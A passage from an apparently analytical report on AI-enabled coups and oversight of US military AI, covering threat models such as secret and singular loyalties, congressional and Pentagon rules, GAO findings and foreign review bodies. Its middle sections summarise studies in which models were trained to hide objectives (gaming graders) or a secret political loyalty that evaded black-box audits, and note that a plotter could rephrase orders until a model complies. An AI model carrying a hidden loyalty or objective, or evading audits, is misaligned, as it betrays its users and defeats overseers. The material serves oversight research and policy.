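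Forethought adds two slower effects. AI could remove the friction in large bureaucracies that limits how far a leader can impose his will on a country. By analyzing personal data at low cost, it could also make it practical to prosecute more political enemies than any human staff could handle.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) conclude in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy with AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. They say this would require AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025.

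Part of the danger they describe is singular loyalty, where an AI system is openly designed to obey one leader rather than an office, a chain of command or the law. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. A leader who had replaced enough of them with singularly loyal systems would not need to win anyone over, and strikes would lose much of their force. There was a small human version of this in South Korea when Yoon used his presidential security forces to resist arrest, though their members, being people, could have changed their minds. He is serving seven years for it.

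An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects, because AI systems may eventually do most of the work of building their successors. If a chief executive planted a loyalty in one generation, that generation could plant it in the next, and an army could eventually buy a system that had passed all its tests but still had the hidden loyalty.

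Their remaining worry is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have capabilities that nobody else can match. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the largest AI company will have access to about 10^23 FLOP per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert at once. This is only a rough illustration, because the range spans a factor of ten thousand and nobody has demonstrated that efficiency. Even a million copies would be close to the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces.

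These dangers reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI could get expert advice on where to deploy loyal systems. A company's leader could use that access to hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. If openly loyal AI had already replaced the company's staff, fewer people would be left to notice. Making AI do what its developers intend would not help, since the developers may be the ones with bad intentions.

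### How convincing is the coup argument?

Armies automate slowly, and none is close to replacing its soldiers. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious but think competition could rush them, and the Pentagon's request for $55 billion for autonomous warfare suggests some urgency. Davidson and colleagues also note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter would therefore need to automate only some of the units near the capital. The slow pace of military automation is still a strong reason to doubt a robot coup in the next few years, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss the gradual route, in which a leader uses AI for surveillance, propaganda and pursuing opponents, because that is mostly office work.

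A plotter would also face rivals with their own AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that the danger is significantly higher if one project is far ahead, so competition between developers does offer protection. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use competing models to examine what the executive was doing. But this protection depends on the rivals staying in business and online. The US government has already taken Anthropic's models offline for nineteen days, and a government preparing to seize power would have stronger motives to do the same. Davidson and colleagues also think that a project whose AI automates research could quickly pull far ahead of its competitors, leaving little time for anyone to restore the balance.

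Someone planning a coup also has to be sure that the AI systems will work on the day, and present models make odd mistakes. Davidson and colleagues reply that badly controlled AI could still help a coup succeed temporarily, before taking power for itself. That is a reason to worry about unreliable AI, but it doesn't show that a sensible plotter would use it.

A better reply is that the plotter could test his orders on the model in advance. Yoon could not try out his orders on the colonels without warning them. A leader with his own copy of a model could give it the same order a thousand times in private, changing the wording until it complied. The colonels also decided separately, whereas copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way, so wording that works on one might work on all of them. A model may behave differently in the real situation, but the tests would still give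 the plotter evidence about compliance that human conspiracies have lacked.

These arguments make it easier to see the danger of replacing people who can refuse orders, which arises well before anyone has an army of robots. They don't show that an AI-enabled coup is likely, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one.

### Training AI to follow the law

If AI takes over jobs in which people used to refuse orders, its developers could train it to refuse too. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which would reject illegal actions even when they serve the person it works for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) bases this idea on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Human agents still have a duty to obey the law, so an employer can't escape the law by delegating an illegal task. Without an equivalent rule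 for AI, a leader could give the task to a machine that had no such duty. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an emerging field called legal alignment, which studies more broadly whether and why AI agents should obey the law.

Laws written for people do not always suit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many legal concepts depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a model, and that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. An official who reads one citizen's public posts does little damage, but a system that reads everyone's posts every day gives the government a power that legislators did not anticipate, and it may not break any law. An AI system designed to follow the law would not prevent this surveillance until legislators changed the law.

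A leader can also give an order the form of law. Yoon's decree banned the activities of the National Assembly and the political parties, and he argued that a national crisis created by the opposition justified it. The Constitutional Court took 111 days from receiving the impeachment motion to rule against him, but Colonel Kim had 19 minutes between the declaration and the first request from the helicopters. An AI system in his place would have had to decide in those minutes whether to treat a presidential decree as the law or as a violation of it.

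Colonel Kim only had to notice that a flight request lacked a clear purpose; he did not have to settle the constitutional question. Colonel Yoon Bi-na likewise relied on ordinary legal procedure, pointing out that a search requires specific criminal allegations. Such rules are much easier to build into software than a general theory of legality, but they would not stop a plotter who took care to complete the paperwork properly.

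South Korea has found it difficult to write a rule on refusing orders even for humans. Article 25 of its law on military service requires soldiers to obey official orders. In November 2025 the government announced plans to remove obedience requirements for soldiers and civil servants, as Hwang reported in *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (2025). The defence ministry proposed that soldiers could refuse clearly illegal orders without being worse off. By February its draft provided only for raising objections when people disagreed about an order's legality. The ministry later considered a compromise in which soldiers would object first, so that someone could assess the order, and refuse only in specific cases, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. Parliament has meanwhile made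 constitutional education compulsory for soldiers to help them recognise unlawful orders, according to Asia Today's Korean-language report *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다*.

### The cost of refusing in battle

Yoo Yongwon, an opposition lawmaker, argued that a right to refuse illegal orders could undermine the command system an army depends on, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*. His objection is stronger when applied to machines. An air-defence system that delays an intercept to assess its legality may let a missile through. A soldier's mistaken refusal involves one person, but a fault that causes mistaken refusals in a widely used model could appear in every unit at once, and an enemy who discovered it could trigger it deliberately.

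If unlawful orders are rare, even an accurate AI system could be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose a military gives its AI systems a million orders, of which ten are plainly unlawful. The systems refuse 99% of the unlawful orders and only 0.1% of the lawful ones. About 1,000 of their roughly 1,010 refusals would then be mistakes. Commanders would not tolerate this, and soldiers would soon learn to bypass the safeguard.

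There would be far fewer mistaken refusals if the systems considered refusing only a narrow class of orders, such as those to use force against the country's own citizens, legislature or election officials. Suppose 1,000 of the million orders fall into this class, including the ten unlawful ones. With the same error rates, the systems would refuse about eleven orders, ten of them correctly. They would carry out all other orders without assessing whether they were lawful. Preventing war crimes abroad would therefore need other safeguards, but this approach covers the orders that matter most for a coup.

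Milder forms of refusal are also possible, such as a system asking for the purpose of an order, requiring a second officer's confirmation or passing the decision to a human lawyer. A delay of 40 minutes was valuable in Seoul, and it would do little harm to most lawful operations against a parliament. The same delay would seriously hamper a missile intercept, so legal checks on intercepts have to happen earlier, when officers decide which targets a system may engage and under what conditions.

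Developers would set out these choices in a model specification, which states how a model should behave and what it should refuse. Davidson and colleagues want specifications to forbid help with coups, and to stop AI that does research from helping anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty. Forethought wants researchers to work through many borderline cases in government use and to build broad public support for a minimal set of limits, because a model that refuses too much would be of little use. It notes that the US government already requires its AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but considers current methods of measuring these qualities insufficient.

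A government could accept limits of this sort more easily than limits imposed by a company. A refusal that the government knowingly agreed to before buying would not obviously break the June memorandum's rule against suppliers altering military systems without approval, although a federal appeals court has sided with the Pentagon in its dispute over Anthropic's limits. After the purchase, however, an agency that holds the weights could train the refusals away. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security strong enough to keep even senior executives from accessing a version of the model without its safeguards. In a government project, that security would have to prevent ministers and generals from gaining the same access.

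### Dividing control and keeping records

Limits inside a model are more useful if no single person can command every copy of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that nobody should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought suggests limiting the autonomous force under any one person, restricting where weapons can operate and requiring several people to authorise their use. If a few battalions are enough for a coup, the limit has to be low, and it has to apply in some form even to a president who lawfully commands all the armed forces.

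Yoon's calls show how such a limit could work. He called the national police chief directly six times on the night of the declaration, and he bypassed the normal chain of command to reach the deputy head of the intelligence service. AI systems that accepted orders only from designated officers, each able to withhold consent, would not have acted on such calls. This would let people refuse orders at a few important points even if AI did the rest of the work. A president could still replace the officers, but that takes time and other people would notice.

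Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, again an invented figure. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three models are compromised falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Buying from several companies therefore makes a total takeover less likely but a partial one more likely, and it is worthwhile only if no single supplier's systems could carry out a coup by themselves. The models would also have to be independent. Two companies that trained on each other's output, or hired the same contractor to prepare their data, could share a flaw.

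Having more suppliers would do little to prevent singular loyalty, because the buyer would be asking for it. A president who wanted every AI system to obey him personally could require that in every contract. A company could refuse, but it would lose the business to one that didn't.

Records of what government AI does could help guard against both kinds of loyalty. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, treat the logs as federal records and have software flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. AI is in some ways easier to supervise than people, because it writes out much of its reasoning and leaves a record that other AI systems can search. Colonel Kim made his three refusals by radio or telephone. A log would have recorded each request, the fact that it gave no purpose, and his reply.

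Such a log would be most useful against a slow abuse of power. A coup can be over in a night, before any committee meets, so the log would help only if a flag reached someone who could act within minutes. The reviewing software also needs to come from a different developer, since a secretly loyal model could overlook misconduct by its own copies. The no-records clauses common in government contracts conflict with keeping such a log.

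### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Before a government deploys a model, auditors could look for objectives that its developer has not disclosed. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders that developers use in training, even by giving answers users would not want, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

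The experiment shows that auditors can find a planted objective when they have enough access. With only four teams, it can't show which part of that access mattered most. The objective also affected many of the model's answers, which makes it easier to find than a loyalty that stays hidden until a particular moment.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something closer to that by training three sizes of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, to favour one politician. The models were trained to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In new test conversations, they showed this loyalty about 70% of the time when they were supposed to, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

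Like the unsuccessful team in the earlier experiment, the auditors in this study could only exchange text with the model. They tried five techniques, from asking it directly about its loyalties to starting its answer for it and letting it continue. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew and tested versions trained on the planted examples mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary data. The table gives the share of attempts that exposed the loyalty, as a range across techniques and model sizes.

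| What the auditors knew | Main models | Models trained on diluted data |
|---|---|---|
| A model may have a hidden objective | 0% | 0% |
| It may have a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The person it serves, but not the situation | 0–17% | 0–3% |

Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so 17% means five successes. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better at these levels of knowledge. When it knew both the politician and the situation, it triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models. But the smallest model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before this training, so an auditor who didn't compare results from before and after could have wrongly concluded that a model had received the training.

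Searching every possibility would be expensive. An auditor who suspected any of 100 people and 1,000 activating situations would need two million conversations to test each combination 20 times. A government could start with a short list of people, since only a few are in a position to plant a loyalty or benefit much from it. In this study, however, knowing the right name helped little.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random samples from each training set were. Five of the seven samples with the highest rating were planted when planted examples made up an eighth of the data, and one of three was when they made up about a thirty-second. A single correct warning may be enough to start an investigation, but these numbers are tiny, and the monitor gave its highest rating to fewer than half of the planted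 examples expected in a sample of 100. Other researchers have passed hidden traits to models through data that looks harmless, a technique that might defeat this check altogether. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, although earlier work on simpler hidden triggers suggests that such methods could do better.

The study offers some support for the view that a plotter could not rely on secretly loyal AI. The models trained on diluted data showed the loyalty in at most 3% of conversations with the automated auditor, though they had shown it in more than half of the standard tests. A plotter would need a loyalty that worked in situations nobody had rehearsed. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker with better training data could close that gap. Their models are also far smaller than frontier models, and the loyalty they tested consists of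 encouraging a user, which is much less than carrying out a plan over months.

Both experiments suggest that a government's auditors should insist on seeing the training data, and preferably the weights, before they trust a model. A company might resist because these are its most valuable secrets, but a large customer can make access a condition of the contract. If the government built the model itself, its auditors depend for access on the same executive whose loyalty tests they are supposed to check, unless a legislature or court can order the executive to provide it.

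## Laws, legislatures and watchdogs over military AI

Congress can ban particular uses of AI by the US executive, refuse to fund its AI systems, or order it to open them to inspection. So far it has left most of the detailed rules on military AI to the Pentagon, which can rewrite them. Whether those rules would constrain a determined president or defence secretary depends on who can undo them and how quickly.

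### Which American rules are hardest to undo

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A new law, which needs both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Compulsory reports to Congress on autonomous weapons |
| Budget condition | A new law, or simply waiting if it covers one year's money | Limits on officials' travel until they meet a target |
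| Department directive or instruction | The signature of the defence secretary or another senior official | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| Memo | Another memo | The 2021 tenets for responsible AI |

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a limit on military AI that President Trump opposed would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That hurdle makes a new limit hard to pass, but it would also protect the limit from a later president.

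Congress can also attach conditions to money. These are binding because officials break the law if they spend money Congress has not approved. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill would restrict officials' travel until they met set objectives. However, conditions on a single year's money expire with it, so Congress must pass them again to keep them in force.

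The administration has tried to fund some of its largest AI spending outside the ordinary budget, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. It requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones this way, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House committee that writes the annual spending bills called this "risky and uncoordinated". Its Senate counterpart moved nearly $69 billion of the wider request back into the ordinary budget, and offered an additional $3 billion to the autonomous warfare group for which the Pentagon had sought $55 billion. The vote on AI infrastructure may matter more than many clauses that mention AI by name, because approval would bring the state closer to owning machines on which it could train its own frontier models.

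On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo starting Project Agincourt, a plan for a new military command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* sets out how far his authority goes. The memo could immediately empower an office to coordinate spending and design a new way of buying autonomous systems. The president can create the command itself under existing law if he tells Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may require a statute. Without waiting for a statute, his staff had set near-term deadlines for the command in an internal memo by December, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

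### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it adds a senior review for weapons with the least human involvement. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

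Officials start by classifying the weapon. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself towards a chosen ship, engages only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons are normally exempt from the senior review, as are some autonomous ones, including human-supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship or base.

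The remaining autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intended or will otherwise stop or ask an operator for input, and that there is a plan for testing it.

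Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place, and the three officials examine the test results, the operators' training and controls, and a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The president appoints all of these officials with the Senate's consent, so the directive is a check within the executive branch.

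Congress has gained some insight into the process. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The next year's act requires the Pentagon to report annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and those it has excused from review.

In June 2026 Trump's national security memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, because the law requires it to notify congressional committees but not the public.

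That possibility is plausible, because the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets by itself. These accounts can both be true, since the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones. Directive 3000.09 would allow those future systems too, provided the weapons passed review.

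### Why the directive misses general-purpose models

A language model that suggests targets to an officer is not a weapon under the directive, because the officer still selects what to strike. The directive also excludes cyber tools and unarmed platforms. Claude's reported work inside Maven, the targeting platform, would therefore not have needed the senior review, even though it helped produce about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team checking those targets one at a time would have had 86 seconds for each. At that pace, it is hard to tell whether an officer is selecting targets or accepting a machine's selections, but the directive treats both as human selection.

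Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon's use of AI has also exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the existing definitions. An update could help with targeting by taking into account how much time and information the officer has. But it wouldn't cover a model that drafts war plans or reads intercepted messages unless the Pentagon stopped treating the directive as being about weapons.

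If engineers put a general-purpose model inside a drone and let it pick targets, the whole drone would need review. The directive also calls for retesting after software changes to confirm that safety features still work. A military that replaced its models every few months would have to repeat those tests each time.

Other Pentagon rules cover parts of the gap. An instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to code that is critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must record which models they used, and suppliers must let designated officials audit how people use their tools. These rules are sensible and more specific than much of what the Pentagon has written about AI and force, but they apply only to writing software.

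### The January strategy and the case for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set a target of adopting new models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. These include much of the Pentagon's procedure for testing and approving software and, on a plain reading, Directive 3000.09, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. The board therefore considerably weakens the constraints in the lower half of the table above.

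KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes the reasons Hegseth gave in a speech at SpaceX that month. He said staffing and committee cycles took months and years, and that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. His supporters can point to the official who needed four hours on government systems for a job that took him twenty minutes at home. If an approval takes a year, soldiers get a model that its developer has already replaced.

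The argument is most convincing where delay gets people killed. In September, Hegseth told officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A base under drone attack cannot wait for a committee, and services need not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which gives busy officials an incentive to approve.

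Thirty days is very short for targeting and other uses where a rare error can be catastrophic. If a model made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a hypothetical rate, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 1,000 trials a day for the whole month. They could run that many in simulation, but only if the simulation were realistic enough to produce the mistake. The strategy could have set different deadlines for a model that schedules maintenance and one that ranks targets.

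### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a study of responsible AI at the Pentagon. It did the study in response to a provision in a Senate report. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each, from a pool of more than 300. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance.

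GAO compared these projects with six tenets from the Pentagon's 2021 memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow them. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

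Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, four out of 10 would be compatible with about 12% to 74% of all projects, or roughly 40 to 220 of the 300. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so that range is only a guide. The officials also assessed their own work, and some projects were at such an early stage that their teams may not have finished writing the requirements.

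The sample is more useful as evidence against the claim that such lapses are rare. If only 5% of the Pentagon's projects had requirements out of line with the tenets, a random draw of ten would include four or more such projects about once in a thousand draws. If lapses were that rare, GAO would have had to pick unusually bad projects to get this result, and there is no indication that it did. The survey doesn't show whether the lapses matter, because a maintenance tool without continuous monitoring is much less worrying than a targeting tool without it.

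GAO's findings about the oversight system itself don't depend on the sample. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Responsible AI Council, where different parts of the department share information, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025 (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*). During that gap, four of the surveyed components ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased.

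The division's position in the bureaucracy is awkward as well. It belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, whose head, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is responsible for accelerating the adoption of AI across the military. GAO argues that the two aims are compatible because responsible practices let the Pentagon adopt AI faster. That is probably true of a project that would otherwise fail in the field, but an official with a 30-day target may think only about meeting it.

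GAO recommended a charter for the council and a remedy for the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. GAO had earlier asked the Pentagon to define its AI workforce, and as of September 2025 GAO's tracker recorded no new information from the department. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on that recommendation and another old one. The department can leave GAO's advice undone for years unless Congress writes it into law.

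The Pentagon's own inspector general had found similar delays in 2024, reporting that the AI office was overdue with its AI policy and with the plan for carrying out its strategy (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s*). Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The head of GAO is harder to intimidate, because the term is 15 years and only Congress can remove him or her.

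### What Congress might put into law

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI in 2026, including the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act and the HALO Act. Their best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The fiscal 2027 act had not yet become law at the start of December. The House had passed its version 219 to 206 in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators were merging the House text with the one approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee.

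The Senate committee's draft is the more ambitious on AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted these provisions into the draft. The draft would write Directive 3000.09's review process into statute, so that no secretary could cancel it alone.

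The draft would also clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. This requirement could be the draft's most useful provision, because people investigating a bad strike would not have to rely only on the memories of those involved.

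A separate clause would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, a provision the committee left out. The committee's ban would allow AI a large role in nuclear planning, because a president who chooses among options prepared by a machine still makes the launch decision. The committee was also less specific than other Democratic senators about protecting Americans from domestic surveillance, which is the most serious omission for anyone who fears that a government might use AI against its own citizens.

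The House version would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The committee text sent to the House floor in June also had a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Because the Senate draft also has a register of failures and near misses, some form of incident reporting looks likelier to survive the negotiations than the Senate's rules on human control.

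In October the Republican senator Jim Banks joined Gillibrand in proposing a bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to AI companies that have Pentagon deals of $100 million or more and meet other conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and whether their models had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report incidents such as theft of the weights within 72 hours, and other material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The bill would give the Pentagon far more information about the AI it buys, but it would not limit how the Pentagon uses that AI, and a president planning to misuse AI would receive the same reports.

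None of this is certain to become law. Negotiators still disagreed over total spending and the war with Iran, and the senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Trump vetoed the defence act for fiscal 2021, and Congress overrode him. Even a strong text would need funding. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether AI systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

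Democrats take control of the committees in January 2027 and have promised subpoenas, but they disagree on how to organise the work. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. The defence and intelligence committees already have cleared staff and established access, which a new panel would need time to build. But a model that serves soldiers, spies and police falls under several committees, and each may see only the uses it oversees.

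### Review in Britain, France, NATO and China

No other military power has an obvious solution to the problem of independence.

| | Who reviews military AI | Independence | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Responsible officers in the Ministry of Defence, its lawyers, and an advisory ethics panel | Officers and lawyers belong to the ministry; the panel includes outsiders but has no veto | The general rules, but not the legal reviews of individual weapons |
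| France | The armed forces ministry, advised by a defence ethics committee | The minister appoints the committee | The committee's main opinions |
| NATO | A review board of member states' representatives | The members review common standards and keep control of their own forces | Principles and summaries of strategy |
| China | The military and the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which commands it | None from the party | Diplomatic position papers |

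Britain's rulebook, published in November 2024, requires each part of the defence ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI and sends riskier projects to higher levels for approval. Parliament has had limited influence. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and ministers declined. British surveillance has the kind of watchdog that military AI lacks. Judges with access to secret files must approve the intelligence agencies' most intrusive warrants, and their office publishes an annual report. This suggests that secrecy and independent review can coexist, at least for decisions that agencies can present to a judge one at a time.

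In 2021, France's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of engagement without human control, but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. France's official position has followed the same distinction. The committee gave ministers a clear position to defend in public, but as an advisory body it cannot inspect a weapon or stop a project.

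NATO created its Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to develop common standards for responsible AI. The board cannot prevent a member from fielding a system that does not meet them. Its influence comes mostly from what the alliance buys for its own headquarters and from member states' desire for compatible equipment.

China has called for human control over military AI in papers submitted to the United Nations, but it has no known public counterpart to the US Directive 3000.09. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling the army, so it may have reason to distrust weapons that act without orders. An unpublished rule requiring human control would help protect the party from its generals, but it would give citizens no protection from the party. Foreign governments also could not verify that such a rule existed, which would limit how much it reassured them.

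### How secrecy weakens outside control

US law allows officials to limit briefings on the Pentagon's most sensitive programmes to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Those members may be unable to discuss what they learn with colleagues, or with an engineer who could tell them whether it makes sense. This is a bigger problem for AI programmes, because a legislator without technical help may not know how important it is to ask whether the Pentagon has retrained a model to stop refusing requests.

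Auditors have the same problem with scope. A 2022 GAO review found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI projects left out classified activities, so an auditor sampling from it would miss them. The defence secretary may also stop an inspector general's audit to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress, which gives legislators a written record to pursue.

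Courts usually require a plaintiff who can show harm, and people rarely know that a secret system has selected them for attention. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law by five votes to four because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Even when a plaintiff can show harm, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The Supreme Court established the privilege's modern form in 1953, when widows of civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the accident report. The Air Force argued that disclosure would reveal secret equipment, and the Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

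If official channels fail, insiders may still report problems. Members of the armed forces may take complaints to Congress or an inspector general, and the law forbids reprisals against them. Employees of defence contractors have similar protection when they report a breach of law connected with a contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer worried about a new model's behaviour might struggle to fit the concern into any of these categories, particularly before the model has caused harm. These protections do not cover someone who gives classified information to a newspaper.

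Intelligence staff have a special route for reporting an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it. Congress obtained it only because the inspector general had told the committees about it. Trump fired the inspector general the following year.

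The complaint reached Congress because someone heard about the president's conduct from several officials and understood what it meant. If AI systems did more of those officials' work, fewer people would be able to notice such conduct, and a model has no legal right to contact a committee. The target-selection records proposed in the Senate's draft could replace some of that human knowledge, but only if someone outside the chain of command is allowed to read them.

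## Limits that AI companies set on government use

When judges, auditors and legislators cannot see how a government uses AI, the company that supplies the AI may still have some influence. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or decline to sell. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the government responded by excluding the company from defence work. One court found the exclusion unlawful, while another upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law.

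### What a supplier controls after delivery

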